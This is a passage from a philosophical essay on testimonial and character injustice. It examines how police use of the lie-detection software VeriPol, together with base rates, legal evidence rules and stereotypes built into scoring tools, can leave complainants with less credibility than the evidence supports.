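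The police's treatment of Duwayne Brooks in London in 1993 is a real example of the third kind, or something close to it. Brooks, who was black, was the main witness when a gang of white teenagers murdered his friend Stephen Lawrence, a black eighteen-year-old, at a bus stop. Fricker discusses the case in *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, using the report of the official inquiry. The police seem to have assumed that there had been a fight, and they treated Brooks as part of the trouble. They took his distress for aggression. The only senior officer who arrived before the ambulance didn't try to find out from him what had happened, and nobody seems to have properly accepted what he did say. Fricker counts both the failure to ask and the failure to believe him as testimonial injustices. The assumption that Brooks had been fighting looks like a character injustice too, although Andrews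 and Chiazor's definition leaves it unclear whether treatment alone can count as an attack on someone's character.

### When the attack is on honesty

Most criticisms of a witness affect only part of what she says. If the detective learns that Marta misread her watch, he will doubt the time she gave for the robbery and not much else, but if he learns that she is a liar, he has a reason to doubt everything she says.

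Suppose he expects an honest complainant's statements to be true 95% of the time and a liar's 50% of the time. At first he thinks there is a 5% chance that Marta is a liar, so his confidence in any one of her statements is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 93%. The officer's note raises that 5% to 60%. His confidence then falls to 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.50, or 68%, whether she is describing the thief or the contents of her bag. An accusation of dishonesty is especially hard to answer, because if she denies being a liar, he now thinks there is only a 40% chance that the denial is true, down from 95%.

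At Tom Robinson's trial, the prosecutor, Mr Gilmer, attacks Tom's character, and the jurors commit the testimonial injustice by disbelieving him. Gilmer asks Tom why he was scared if he had a clear conscience. In Fricker's reading, Gilmer deliberately controls the jurors by appealing to the usual hostile images of black men. Atticus Finch sees the connection between the attack and the disbelief, and in his closing speech he names the assumption that all black people lie alongside the assumption that they are all immoral.

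Attacks on other traits can also make a person less likely to be believed, though usually on a narrower range of subjects. McGlynn, in *Epistemic Injustice: Phenomena and Theories*, discusses widespread images of black women as hypersexual, which make it harder for them to be recognised as knowers when they report a sexual assault. Word lists tend to blur the distinction between attacks on credibility and attacks on other traits. *See Me, Believe Me* (2024), a study of doctors' notes, counts both "faking" and "user" as terms of testimonial injustice. A doctor who writes "faking" accuses the patient of lying, but "user" refers to drugs and lowers the patient's credibility only if the reader assumes that people who take drugs also lie.

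### What makes an attack unjustified

Andrews and Chiazor treat a stereotype as evidence of character injustice, because a stereotype isn't based on the truth about the particular person. They rightly leave stereotypes out of the definition. If a neighbour makes up a story that Marta poisoned his dog, he attacks her character without relying on a stereotype. Character injustice doesn't require prejudice either. A careless journalist who confuses Marta with a convicted fraudster of the same name does her a character injustice, whereas in Fricker's example a careless web search leads to no testimonial injustice.

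A stereotype is also weaker evidence than they suggest. For the headline about Meghan's clothes, their software produced the "stereotype" of "personal spending habits", which they took as a sign of character assassination because it concerns a personal attribute. But the phrase doesn't mention any group, so it is a topic, not a stereotype. Fair criticism of a politician who wasted public money on suits could raise the same topic.

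Motive doesn't determine whether someone has suffered a character injustice either. Andrews and Chiazor take their definition of character assassination from Martijn Icks and colleagues: "the deliberate destruction of an individual's reputation or credibility". A reporter who sets out to end a minister's career by proving that he took bribes fits that definition. Malice is a reason to examine the evidence more closely, but if her evidence is good, she does him no character injustice. The journalist who mixed up the two Martas committed a character injustice without meaning to destroy anyone's reputation. Character assassination may often lead to character injustice, as Andrews and Chiazor write, but either can occur without the other.

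Truth is a more promising test. It is usually a complete defence in defamation law, which protects people's reputations against damaging false statements. In England and Wales, under the Defamation Act 2013, the publisher must show that the damaging claim is substantially true. In the United States, a person who sues a newspaper over a matter of public concern must prove that the claim is false.

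Andrews and Chiazor's definition is broader because it includes unfair criticism even when the picture of the person is accurate. Suppose a newspaper ends its report of the robbery by mentioning that Marta was convicted of shoplifting thirty years ago. This is true but has nothing to do with the robbery, and readers may wonder whether she deserves their sympathy. English law makes an exception to the defence of truth for some cases like this. Under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, a publisher who maliciously reveals a conviction that the law treats as spent cannot rely on that defence. So a true statement can be a character injustice, but only if it has some further fault, such as irrelevance or a misleading selection of facts, since otherwise every unwelcome truth would count. Andrews and Chiazor's program doesn't check whether a statement is true, which they list as future work.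 Its flags can suggest that someone has attacked a person's character, but not that the attack was unjustified.

The US Federal Rules of Evidence restrict attacks on character even when they are true. Rule 404 generally bars evidence of a person's character or past wrongs when it is used to show that the person acted in character on a particular occasion. Prosecutors normally can't prove a theft by showing that the defendant tends to steal. They may use past acts for other purposes, such as establishing a motive, and they may rebut a defendant's evidence of his own good character. The rule is meant to stop jurors from giving character evidence too much weight or punishing a defendant for his bad character.

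Rule 608 allows lawyers to attack only one part of a witness's character, her truthfulness. They can call someone else to testify that she has a reputation for lying or to give an opinion that she is untruthful. The judge may let them ask her about particular acts that bear on her truthfulness, but they generally can't bring in other evidence to prove those acts (a separate rule deals with criminal convictions). Once they have attacked her truthfulness, her side may present evidence that she is truthful.

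These rules bind courts, not detectives or newspapers, but they suggest a workable reading of "unjustified". An attack is justified only if evidence about this person supports it and the trait matters to what the audience has to decide. The record of Marta's two invented robberies meets both conditions. The story about her children would be irrelevant even if it were true. The officer's remark that she is "the type" to invent robberies lacks evidence about her, since it rests only on what other people have done, and Rule 404 restricts inferences even from a person's own past.

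A speaker's character is also usually more relevant to testimony than to argument. *Improved Models for Media Bias Detection and Subcategorization* (2024) lists "ad hominem bias", which means attacking the character or motives of someone making an argument instead of the argument. Such attacks are usually irrelevant because readers can assess the argument for themselves. But when Marta says that a man took her bag, the detective has to rely partly on her, so good evidence about her honesty is relevant.

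### Is the wrong epistemic?

Fricker reserves "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people as knowers, and many character injustices don't fit that definition. A reader can come to think Meghan extravagant without doubting her knowledge or honesty. The headline then wrongs her by damaging her reputation, which may be serious without being epistemic. It may also leave readers with a false belief, but that harms the readers as knowers, not Meghan.

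Andrews and Chiazor argue that the coverage of Meghan also led to testimonial injustice, because it left some readers unwilling to believe her. That is plausible, but their study measured the wording of headlines and people's opinions of that wording, not whether anyone believed her less afterwards.

An attack on someone's honesty is much more plausibly an epistemic wrong. In Craig's story about a community looking for people who can supply true beliefs, members with a false reputation for lying are rejected as informants before they speak. For the same reason, an unfounded label of "liar" wrongs Marta as a giver of knowledge as soon as others accept it, even if she has nothing to tell them at the time.

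How to classify other cases depends on how broadly one understands being a knower. Stephen Lawrence's mother, Doreen, told the inquiry that a senior detective had said she had obviously been "primed" to ask questions. He belittled her ability to think for herself but did not call her a liar, and she was asking for information rather than giving it. According to McWilliams, the philosopher Christopher Hookway argued that prejudice can also wrong people when it keeps others from taking their questions seriously, and Fricker agreed to extend testimonial injustice to such cases. On that broader view, the detective's remark was an epistemic wrong as well as an insult.

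## Checking whether the label gives less credibility than the evidence supports

Anyone who claims that a label has caused a credibility deficit needs at least a rough estimate of both the credibility the hearer gives the speaker and the credibility the evidence supports. Treating credibility as a probability simplifies Fricker's idea, but it makes some mistakes much easier to see.

Under Fricker's standard, a speaker should get as much credibility as the evidence supports, whether or not she is telling the truth. Marta was robbed, but the detective can't know that and may have good reason for doubt. If the evidence makes her account 70% likely to be true and he is 70% confident in it, she suffers no credibility deficit, even though she is honest.

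### The same flag in two police forces

A police force might receive 1,000 robbery reports, of which 50 are false. If its software is right 90% of the time about both kinds of report, it flags 45 of the false reports and 95 of the 950 honest ones. Of the 140 flagged reports, 95 are honest, so there is still about a 68% chance that a flagged complainant is telling the truth.

An officer has heard that the software is "90% accurate" and takes this to mean that a flagged complainant is 90% likely to be lying, so he gives her a credibility of 10%. He has confused the share of honest people whom the software flags (10%) with the share of flagged people who are honest (68%).

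Before the flag, he had reason to be 95% confident in any complainant. The flag is real evidence against this one, and it justifies lowering his confidence by 27 points, to 68%. He lowered it to 10%, and the extra 58 points are a credibility deficit. If he had ignored the flag and stayed at 95%, he would have made the opposite mistake, a credibility excess.

In a second force, half of the 1,000 reports are false. The same software flags 450 false reports and 50 honest ones, so a flagged complainant has a 10% chance of being honest, and the officer's figure is correct.

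| | 50 of 1,000 reports are false | 500 of 1,000 reports are false |
|---|---|---|
| False reports flagged | 45 | 450 |
| Honest reports flagged | 95 | 50 |
| Chance that a complainant is honest, before any flag | 95% | 50% |
| Chance that she is honest, after a flag | 68% | 10% |
| Drop that the flag warrants | 27 points | 40 points |
| Credibility the officer gives her | 10% | 10% |
| Deficit | 58 points | none |

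The software and the officer's reasoning are identical in the two forces, but the base rate, the share of all reports that are false, is different. A flag from this software multiplies the odds that a report is false by nine, because the software flags 90% of false reports and 10% of honest ones. Odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19, and even odds become 9 to 1. In the first force, even a program that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate, so an officer can't work out the odds that a flagged report is false from accuracy alone.

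The 68% applies to a flagged complainant about whom the officer knows nothing else, so an officer who relies only on the flag leaves out any evidence the software hasn't taken into account. Suppose the software hasn't considered Marta's bruised shoulder, and such bruises are three times as common among honest complainants as among liars. The odds that she is honest then rise from 95:45 to 285:45, a probability of about 86%.

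### What VeriPol's accuracy meant

VeriPol's developers, Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues, reduced the words in each robbery report to their dictionary forms and counted them, along with grammatical categories and sentences. They also tried other versions of each count, such as whether a word appeared and what share of the text it made up. A statistical procedure then discarded most of these features. The developers had deleted the names of provinces and regions beforehand, because police in some places detected far more false reports than police in others. Experts attributed this difference to the officers' skill and priorities rather than to more lying in those places.

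The honest reports in the sample tended to be longer, and to describe the attacker or mention a witness or a doctor. The false ones contained more negations and focused on the stolen property, especially expensive phones. They also more often described thieves in motorcycle helmets, attacks from behind, and bags pulled from the victim's shoulder. Marta's robbery was of this kind. If people who invent robberies do favour this story, the similarity is some evidence against her, but an honest victim of such a robbery may also see very little.

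VeriPol scored the officer's written version of the story, so the officer may have influenced the score. In *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, an assessment by a team at the University of Valencia, Martínez Garay (2025) warns that an officer's impression of the complainant may affect how he words the report. If he doubts Marta and writes a short, vague report, VeriPol will score it as more likely to be false. A detective who treats that score as a second opinion then counts the officer's doubt twice.

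To test VeriPol, the developers scored each of the 1,122 reports with a model trained on all the others. It classified 91.5% of them correctly, wrongly flagging 52 of the 534 true reports (9.7%) and missing 43 of the 588 false ones (7.3%). The developers also asked two police officers to judge 659 of the reports from the text alone. One officer called 37% of the true reports false and the other 61%, while VeriPol wrongly flagged 11% of the same true reports. For an honest complainant, this is the best argument in VeriPol's favour, since these officers would have wrongly doubted her far more often.

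The test was easier than real police work, though, because the sample left out uncertain reports, which police stations also have to handle. According to Martínez Garay, the false reports came from closed cases with proof of the lie, typically the complainant's admission. Liars good enough to fool experienced officers would then be missing from the sample, and VeriPol may never have learned to detect them.

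The base rate is a bigger problem. Police had proved only 3.98% of Spain's 2015 robbery reports false. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues thought the real share could be much higher, because 81.25% of cases remained unsolved. They took about 57% as a rough estimate for the whole country, based on the 57.68% share in the department that had exposed the most false reports. Martínez Garay replies that a robbery may stay unsolved simply because it happens quickly and the victim doesn't know the attacker. The department with the most proven false reports is also a poor guide to all the others. With the error rates from VeriPol's test, a flagged complainant has about a 72% chance of being honest if 3.98% of reports are false, and about a 7% chance if 57% are.

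The base rate also affects what Marta's score of 57% means (it has nothing to do with the developers' estimate of 57%). Slightly more than half of VeriPol's training reports were false, so a typical report started with odds of about 1.1 to 1 of being false. A score of 57% means odds of about 1.32 to 1. The wording of Marta's report has therefore raised the odds by a factor of only 1.2. If 5% of real reports are false, her odds go from 1 to 19 to 1.2 to 19, a probability of about 6%. A detective who takes "probably false, 57%" literally gives her 43% when this evidence supports about 94%. In such a population, a report would need a score of about 95% before it was more likely false than true. (This calculation assumes that VeriPol's probabilities were accurate for a sample like the one it learned from.)

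### Why confessions could not confirm the flags

In June 2017, the Spanish police tried VeriPol across ten police departments, for a week in Murcia and a week in Málaga. Two officers who specialised in false reports went to each city to install the software, train the local officers and supervise. They ran every new violent-robbery report through VeriPol, and every 2017 case that was still open. Investigators then questioned complainants whose reports had high scores.

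Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues write that police detected and closed 25 false reports in Murcia and 39 in Málaga. Cardiff University's press release, *Scientists develop lie detector test for written text* (2018), repeats these figures, which add up to 64. But a table in the original paper gives 31 and 49, as does *Applications of Data Science in Policing*, by Liberatore, Quijano-Sánchez and Camacho-Collados. The developers also report that 81.58% of the people questioned in Murcia and 84.78% in Málaga had their cases closed as false, or about 83% overall. These percentages fit 31 closures out of 38 in Murcia and 39 out of 46 in Málaga, so the table seems to be right about Murcia and the paper's text about Málaga.

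These counts are all far above the June averages of 3.33 in Murcia and 12.14 in Málaga. But the comparison makes VeriPol look better than it should, because in an ordinary June no specialists came to work through several months of open cases.

The police closed a case as false only if the complainant confessed. Some liars may not have confessed, so Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues treat the 83% as a lower bound on how often the flags were right. It is a lower bound only if no honest complainant confessed under questioning, and they cite research on false confessions. Most of the confessions were probably genuine, because inventing a robbery is a crime in Spain and few real victims would confess to it.

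But even if every confession was genuine, the closures do not independently confirm the flags, because the flag determined whom the officers questioned and gave them a reason to press for an admission. Nobody gave the same interview to complainants whom VeriPol had cleared. If 83% of them would also have confessed, VeriPol added nothing, whereas a rate as low as 5% would mean it added a great deal. A fair test would mix flagged and unflagged complainants without telling the interviewers which were which. It could also use evidence from outside the interview, such as camera footage.

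The 83% is also hard to reconcile with police records. For a tool with VeriPol's error rates to be right about 83% of the people it flags, roughly 35% of reports would have to be false. Police gave Martínez Garay figures between 2.4% and 5% for 2014 to 2022. Perhaps far more people lie than the police can prove, as the developers believed, or perhaps open cases contain an unusual number of lies. Officers may also have questioned only the flagged people they already found suspicious. Knowing how many reports VeriPol flagged would help, but Martínez Garay points out that the developers never published that number.

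Later figures didn't settle the matter. In 2019 the police ran 49,702 complaints through VeriPol, and 2,338 of them (4.7%) led to a case for inventing a crime. Martínez Garay concludes that either the estimate of 57% was badly wrong or VeriPol was missing most of the lies. According to an interior ministry source in AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*, VeriPol flagged about one complaint in 20. That figure can't be right at the threshold the developers tested, because VeriPol flagged 9.7% of honest reports there and would flag about one complaint in ten even if nobody lied. The source may have meant confirmed cases, or officers may have used a stricter threshold.

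The police also counted opposite results as successes. In the pilot, success meant detecting more false reports. In 2019, a police chief suggested that a 40% fall in detected false reports could mean that VeriPol was deterring liars. Either explanation is possible, but if both a rise and a fall count in the tool's favour, neither result is strong evidence that it works.

By 2022, use of VeriPol had fallen to 3,762 reports. Police told the Valencia team that nobody had checked whether it was still as accurate as in the original sample. The developers had let the police use it for free but wanted payment for maintaining it, and the two sides had not yet reached an agreement. The police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024. The ministry told Civio this was because the tool's results had no validity in court, which does not show how often its flags had been right.

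### How well software detects lies now

Few lie-detection programs do as well as VeriPol did in its developers' test. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) combined results for 3,653 models that classify statements from their text. Average accuracy, adjusted to equal numbers of true and false statements, was 74.4%. Methods that rely on people to code statements by hand, for example for the amount of detail, reach about 70%. Loconte and colleagues therefore suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70–75%, and they don't expect current research practices to raise it.

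If the software in the first imaginary police force were 74.4% accurate about both kinds of report, it would flag 37 liars and 243 honest people. A flagged complainant would still have an 87% chance of being honest, so the flag would justify lowering the complainant's credibility by only eight points.

Even 74.4% may be too optimistic for police work. Only about 12% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used fully verifiable statements, and researchers had tested only 24% of the models on independent data. Accuracy was on average 4.7 points lower on new data. In some earlier studies, it fell to chance level when researchers applied a model to a different kind of lie.

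A high accuracy score can be misleading. VeriPol's method correctly classified 97.5% of the positive reviews in a popular set of hotel reviews, and its developers cited this as part of their evidence that they had outperformed earlier work. But the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, while paid online workers wrote the fake ones. Loconte and colleagues warn that this difference may inflate results, because a program can do well by learning where a review came from. On opinions about the death penalty, VeriPol's method was right only 73% of the time.

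Large language models have not clearly helped so far. In Loconte and colleagues' analysis, models that mostly worked from prompts alone were 1.2 points less accurate than simpler statistical methods. Smaller language models such as BERT, which researchers can train further for the task, were 3.5 points more accurate than the simpler methods. The literature search ended in March 2025, so these results don't cover the much more capable models released since then. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), which tested language models on online, laboratory and courtroom material, notes that signs of deception vary between people and cultures. A police force would have to test a newer model on its own reports before using it.

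People are worse at detecting lies than most of this software. *Hidden in Plain Sight* puts human accuracy at about 54%, and Loconte and colleagues regard software as the best method available. An officer's hunch is therefore very weak evidence, though a flag isn't strong evidence just because software does better. Suppose that 5% of complainants lie and an officer's hunches are right 54% of the time. His hunch that a complainant is lying justifies lowering her credibility only from 95% to about 94%. Marta could suffer a much larger credibility deficit from a detective who trusts his instincts than from one who interprets a mediocre score correctly.

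### Hummel on justified doubt

The philosopher Patrik Hummel thinks people are often too quick to call doubt unjust. In *Privilege Under Review* (2026), he argues that critics of medical AI must show both that someone has received less credibility than they deserve and that prejudice, or whatever else their theory of injustice requires, is the cause. Showing that a tool leads doctors to discount what patients say is not enough, because the evidence may justify doing so. He notes that even the philosophers who first applied Fricker's ideas to illness accept that ill people are not always reliable.

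Hummel takes one of his points from David Coady, who distinguishes two kinds of epistemic injustice. People can be denied a fair share of goods such as education, or they can receive too little credibility. Coady sees a tension between the two. If a society has unjustly kept a group ignorant about some question, its members are more likely to be wrong about it, so giving them less credibility on that question looks less unjust. He prefers to resolve this by separating what people are unjustly ignorant of from what others unjustly disbelieve them about. If Marta had never had the chance to learn how insurance works, the detective could reasonably discount what she said about her policy, but he would have no reason to doubt that a man took her bag.

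Morten Byskov holds that a person can suffer epistemic injustice only if she has relevant knowledge. Airline passengers care about how the pilot flies the plane, but the pilot does them no injustice by ignoring their advice, because most of them know nothing about flying. Hummel suggests that, similarly, if an extremely accurate medical tool predicted addiction much better than patients or doctors could, they might no longer have relevant knowledge about that risk, and ignoring their opinions might not wrong them.

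This is plausible for predictions, since patients may be poor judges of their own future, but much less plausible for testimony about what has already happened. An honest woman whom a lie detector flags still knows that someone robbed her, however accurate the detector is. Its accuracy affects what the detective has reason to believe, but it doesn't change what she knows. So Byskov's condition can't excuse disbelieving Marta about the robbery, although the detective's evidence might.

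Hummel concludes that NarxCare, the prescription-scoring system, does cause epistemic injustice. His evidence includes a study that compared one of its measures with a World Health Organization questionnaire about substance use. Patients whom the measure wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. This is good evidence that some patients receive too little credibility when doctors rely on the measure. But Hummel's own standard also requires a cause such as prejudice, and inaccuracy alone doesn't establish one.

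### When the evidence is unfair

Following the evidence is a weak defence if the evidence itself results from unfair treatment. Hummel accepts that disputes over what counts as evidence can be a source of epistemic injustice. His example is fibromyalgia, a condition whose symptoms standard tests fail to explain. A doctor who accepts only test results will find no support for what these patients tell her, and may think she is being rigorous. Hummel adds that demanding proof of an injustice can also be unjust if the accepted kinds of proof leave out what the victims know. He still thinks people have to rely on evidence, while staying open to changing what they count as evidence.

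Police records have a similar weakness, because they contain only the lies that police looked for and found. Suppose two neighbourhoods each produce 1,000 robbery reports, 50 of them false. Officers question every complainant from the first neighbourhood a second time, but only every fifth complainant from the second. If every liar they question again confesses, they will record 50 false reports in the first neighbourhood and about ten in the second. Software trained on these records could learn to treat expressions common in the first neighbourhood as signs of lying, although people there lie no more than people in the second. A detective who trusted its scores would be following the recorded evidence but would still give those complainants less credibility than they deserve. VeriPol's developers saw part of this danger and deleted place names, but that would not remove regional ways of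 speaking.

This is a reason to distrust the records, but not to assume a deficit wherever a tool casts doubt. We can sometimes show a deficit without knowing the base rate. If the officer's software is right 90% of the time about both true and false reports, then giving a flagged complainant a 10% chance of being honest gives her too little credibility unless at least half of all robbery reports are false. Even if 35% were false, as the Spanish pilot might suggest, her chance of being honest would be 17%.

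Closer cases need better figures, and usually only the police can supply them. In December 2024, Civio asked Spain's interior ministry how many cases VeriPol had processed each year and what share the tool had labelled false, but the ministry refused to provide the data. If complainants have to prove a credibility deficit with numbers that the police won't release, Hummel's requirement will protect bad tools as well as good ones. It would be fairer to make a police force show how much weight its flags should carry before detectives rely on them.

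## Deciding when a stereotype in a tool is an epistemic wrong

Suppose Marta is an immigrant who speaks little of the local language, so the officer took her statement through an interpreter. The software has learned to give the word "interpreter" a weight of 0.7 towards falsehood. That word raises her statement's z from −0.5 to 0.2 and its probability of being false from 38% to 55%, which changes the label to "probably false". The detective trusts the label and gives Marta less credibility than the evidence about her supports. She was merely unlucky when the word "day" tipped her over the threshold, but "interpreter" appears mostly in immigrants' statements, and there is a familiar stereotype that immigrants lie.

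This looks like testimonial injustice, but Fricker's definition of prejudice requires a resistance to counter-evidence that comes from an ethically bad feeling, and software has no evident feelings. Whether it resists counter-evidence depends on what counts as the tool. The installed program is completely resistant, because the weight stays at 0.7 however many honest people use interpreters. But its developers could retrain it on better reports, which might remove the weight in an afternoon. *On Prejudice* (Vinten, 2025) quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who thought that a prejudgement becomes a prejudice only if new knowledge cannot reverse it. The program alone meets this condition, but the program together with a conscientious maintenance team does not.

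### Where the prejudice might be

If the detective already believed that immigrants lie and took the label as proof, he would be an ordinary prejudiced hearer, and Fricker's account would apply to him unchanged. A detective who has no such prejudice and trusts the software is a harder case.

He may be passing on somebody else's prejudice. If the officer who labels the training reports doubts immigrants too readily, the software will learn to underrate their credibility. *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) lists this kind of automated testimonial prejudice among many sources of epistemic injustice in machine learning. The officer would have the feeling that Fricker requires, but he never heard Marta's testimony. Fricker's definition therefore needs a small extension to cover a credibility deficit that one person's prejudice causes in another person's judgement.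 The extension seems harmless, since a manager who orders his staff never to believe a certain group wrongs its members even if he never meets one.

A tool can also pick up a stereotype when everyone who worked on it was fair, which is why some philosophers look to the institution. In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, Fricker describes two ways an institution can discriminate without having prejudiced members. It may have a bad procedure, such as a minimum height for a job, which disadvantages ethnic groups whose average height is lower. Or its members may go along at work with attitudes they don't hold at home. A member of the Black Police Association told the inquiry into Stephen Lawrence's murder that there was "no marked difference between black and white" officers in this respect, because the occupational culture shaped how all of them saw black people. The weight on "interpreter"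 resembles the height rule. Trusting the software's flags could also become part of a police force's culture, so that a detective who ignored one would seem disloyal or naive.

Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, argues that Fricker's focus on individual virtue is important but leaves out the systems through which societies gather and assess testimony. According to Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, “Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions”*, Anderson identifies three causes of credibility deficits that individual virtue cannot cure: people have unequal access to the markers of credibility, they favour members of their own group, and those who spend time together tend to converge on the same view of things, which Anderson calls the shared reality bias. Each can be innocent in an individual. For example, hearers reasonably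 treat signs of education as signs of competence, but if a society has given some groups worse schools, those groups will lack the signs. Anderson concludes that this is an injustice to the speakers (quoted in Concept Cartography's *structural testimonial injustice*).

Honest reports in VeriPol's sample tended to be longer, so length was a marker of credibility. Statements given through an interpreter are often shorter. A program that rewarded length could therefore rate Marta as less credible even if its developers deleted the word "interpreter" and every other sign of where she came from. This could happen without anyone involved thinking badly of immigrants.

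Fricker has since taken up this wider idea. In the programme for the University of Bristol conference *Understanding Epistemic Injustice*, she announced a talk on the shift from a "transactional" testimonial injustice, between a speaker and a hearer, to one that also includes Anderson's structural kind. Christman agrees with Anderson but adds that structural remedies fail when the people who must live with them don't see the point, as has often happened with affirmative action in the United States. If a police force removed the weight on "interpreter" without explaining why, detectives who believed it was a good clue could go on using it in their heads.

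Ma and Valton, an ethicist of belief and a machine-learning scientist, go further and suggest that the tool itself might wrong people. Philosophers have argued that one person can wrong another just by what he believes about her. Ma and Valton extend this to the predictive "beliefs" of programs such as COMPAS, which American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Their proposal doesn't require finding a human at fault, but it assumes that a weight or a score is enough like a belief to wrong someone, which is at least as controversial as the problem the proposal is meant to solve.

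Lawrence Blum's distinction between prejudice and stereotyping makes the proposal less necessary. *Stereotypes And Stereotyping* (Blum 2004) argues that prejudice involves a negative feeling towards a group, whereas stereotyping involves applying a generalisation to its members in a way largely immune to counter-evidence. Someone can stereotype Poles as stupid without disliking them. Blum was writing about people, but on this distinction software can come very close to stereotyping without being prejudiced. The people and institutions that build it, buy it and act on its output can then answer for what it does, without anyone deciding whether a program has attitudes.

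### When the tool predicts the wrong thing

The philosopher Gordon Hull locates the injustice in the target, which is the outcome that developers train a system to predict. Tools that advise judges on whether to release a defendant before trial are supposed to measure how dangerous or unreliable the defendant is, but they often predict another arrest instead. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, and they don't catch everyone who commits a crime, so a tool could predict arrests perfectly and still mismeasure either trait. Hull argues that such systems commit testimonial injustice because their targets are inaccurate and unjust proxies for what the systems are supposed to measure.

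Hull makes the same argument about software that is supposed to recognise criminals from photographs of their faces. The developers of one such system treated court convictions as the truth about who was a criminal, and later called this a serious oversight. They also defended themselves by pointing out that crime is rare in China, so a person the system flagged would have only a 4.39% chance of breaking the law. He thinks this makes matters worse, because someone who acts on the flag gives a 4% chance more weight than almost anything the flagged person could say in their own defence.

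A case reported by The Intercept (2020) shows how records can displace a person's own account. Police in Hardin County, Kentucky, arrested Demontez Campbell for burglary after what he says was a domestic dispute at his own house. An official told him the state's risk algorithm had evaluated him. He had a record of theft and drug charges, none of them violent, and he said on paper he looked like "a real hardened criminal". The authorities considered him likely to flee because he came from Louisville, about an hour's drive away, although he lived in the house where police had arrested him and was in a good position to tell them so.

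Hull's argument faces two objections. The first is that a risk score is not a judgement of anyone's testimony, so it seems to fall outside testimonial injustice. This objection holds when nobody consults the defendant and nothing he could say would be relevant. But Campbell's address was relevant, and Fricker's account covers pre-emptive cases, where prejudice stops people from asking. The second objection comes from Hummel, who requires critics to show a cause, such as prejudice, as well as a deficit. A target can be a poor proxy for ordinary reasons, such as missing paperwork, so Hull's argument is strongest when the gap between the target and the truth comes from unfair treatment. VeriPol's proxy for a false report was a report that police had shown to be false. If police press immigrants harder for confessions, that proxy is unjust as well as inaccurate, and so is the weight on "interpreter".

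### Reporting, applying and scoring

Software can report that a text suggests a stereotype, apply the stereotype to a person, or lower the person's score because of it.

Suppose a program reads the officer's note on Marta's file and outputs, "This note suggests that immigrants invent robberies for the insurance." This output is a report about the note and attributes nothing to Marta. If the report is correct, it may help her, since a supervisor could take the note off the file. If it is mistaken, the officer has a complaint. Fricker thinks such stereotypes influence even people who reject them, so the report could still hurt Marta by reminding the detective of this one. Showing it to an auditor instead would be safer.

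If the program writes "possible motive: insurance money" on Marta's file because she is an immigrant, it applies the stereotype and makes a claim about her without any evidence specific to her. On the reading of "unjustified" given earlier, this claim is a character injustice as soon as others accept it, whether or not the detective believes that she was robbed.

Scoring Marta with the weight of 0.7 lowers her credibility without anyone writing down or even thinking that immigrants lie. It can cause a testimonial injustice that leaves nothing on the file for her to object to. Scoring also differs from applying a stereotype because some stereotypes, such as that immigrants are good cooks, have no effect on credibility.

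Reports easily turn into applications when someone shortens them. A developer stores the program's output, "dishonest, insurance", in a database under Marta's case number, in a column headed "stereotype". A detective who opens the file sees those words next to her name and cannot tell that they describe the officer's note. If another program later uses the column to calculate a risk score, the report also becomes a scoring rule. Tools that generate stereotypes for headlines, such as Andrews and Chiazor's, carry the same risk. Developers can reduce it by storing each report with the text it describes and always naming the writer who made the suggestion.

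### When the group rate is real

Suppose now that a careful check of a random sample finds that 8% of reports taken through an interpreter are false, compared with 4% of other reports. The odds that a report is false would then be roughly twice as high for interpreted reports, which matches the software's weight of 0.7, so the software would have learned a real pattern.

According to the philosopher Tamar Gendler, people face problems whether or not they let such rates influence them. Ignoring the rates is base-rate neglect, which can lead to badly mistaken judgements. Gendler says people who absorb them can face stereotype threat (doing worse on a task because they are aware of a stereotype about their group), errors in recognising faces of other races, and the effort of suppressing an association they reject.

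Puddifoot, in *Stereotypes, Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Dispositions*, accepts that there is a dilemma but thinks Gendler misidentifies the harms. People can suffer stereotype threat just from knowing that others hold the stereotype, and noticing a person's race may be enough to cause the recognition errors. Puddifoot points instead to mistakes that psychologists have linked to stereotyping itself. People remember behaviour selectively and interpret ambiguous behaviour to fit the stereotype. They exaggerate how alike the members of a group are, attribute behaviour to group traits when the situation explains it better, and overlook other facts about who someone is. They also give too little weight to what members of the group tell them.

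Her main example is Alexandra Wilson, a black barrister whom people at court mistook for a defendant three times. When Wilson tried to enter a courtroom to represent a client, people repeatedly told her to go out and wait for an usher. The association of barristers with white men reflects who holds most senior posts in the profession, but it still led people to misread what she was doing.

Software avoids some of these mistakes because it doesn't get tired or forget the cases that don't fit. But it treats everyone with the same input features alike and uses no other information about them, so it can reproduce, on a large scale, two of the worst errors on Puddifoot's list. The people who read its labels can still make all the others.

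Evidence about the individual makes the dilemma much less severe. Suppose a street camera shows a man running off with Marta's bag, and such footage is 50 times more likely if a robbery happened than if it didn't. The probability that she is lying falls from 8% to about 0.17%. For a complainant who needed no interpreter, it falls from 4% to about 0.08%. The gap between the two shrinks from four percentage points to less than a tenth of a point. A detective could then ignore the group rate with almost no loss of accuracy. Relying on a score that left out the footage, however, could lead the detective badly wrong.

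Smith argues that many accurate stereotypes become inaccurate when people apply them to the wrong population. Men are more likely than women to go to football matches, so a journalist with fifteen minutes to find fans in a city centre can reasonably approach a group of men first. In another of her examples, Elsie sits in a pub in her Manchester City shirt after watching the match, and the men around her ignore her view of the referee until a man repeats it. The generalisation was true of women overall, but Elsie's shirt was evidence that she had been watching. Smith suggests that hearers who overlook such obvious evidence are probably prejudiced, since the prejudice that kept other women away from football is likely to have affected them too. She admits that this is hard to prove. Her point about populations is stronger, and it applies directly to software. A figure of 8% may be right for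 all reports taken through interpreters but wrong for those that come with a doctor's note.

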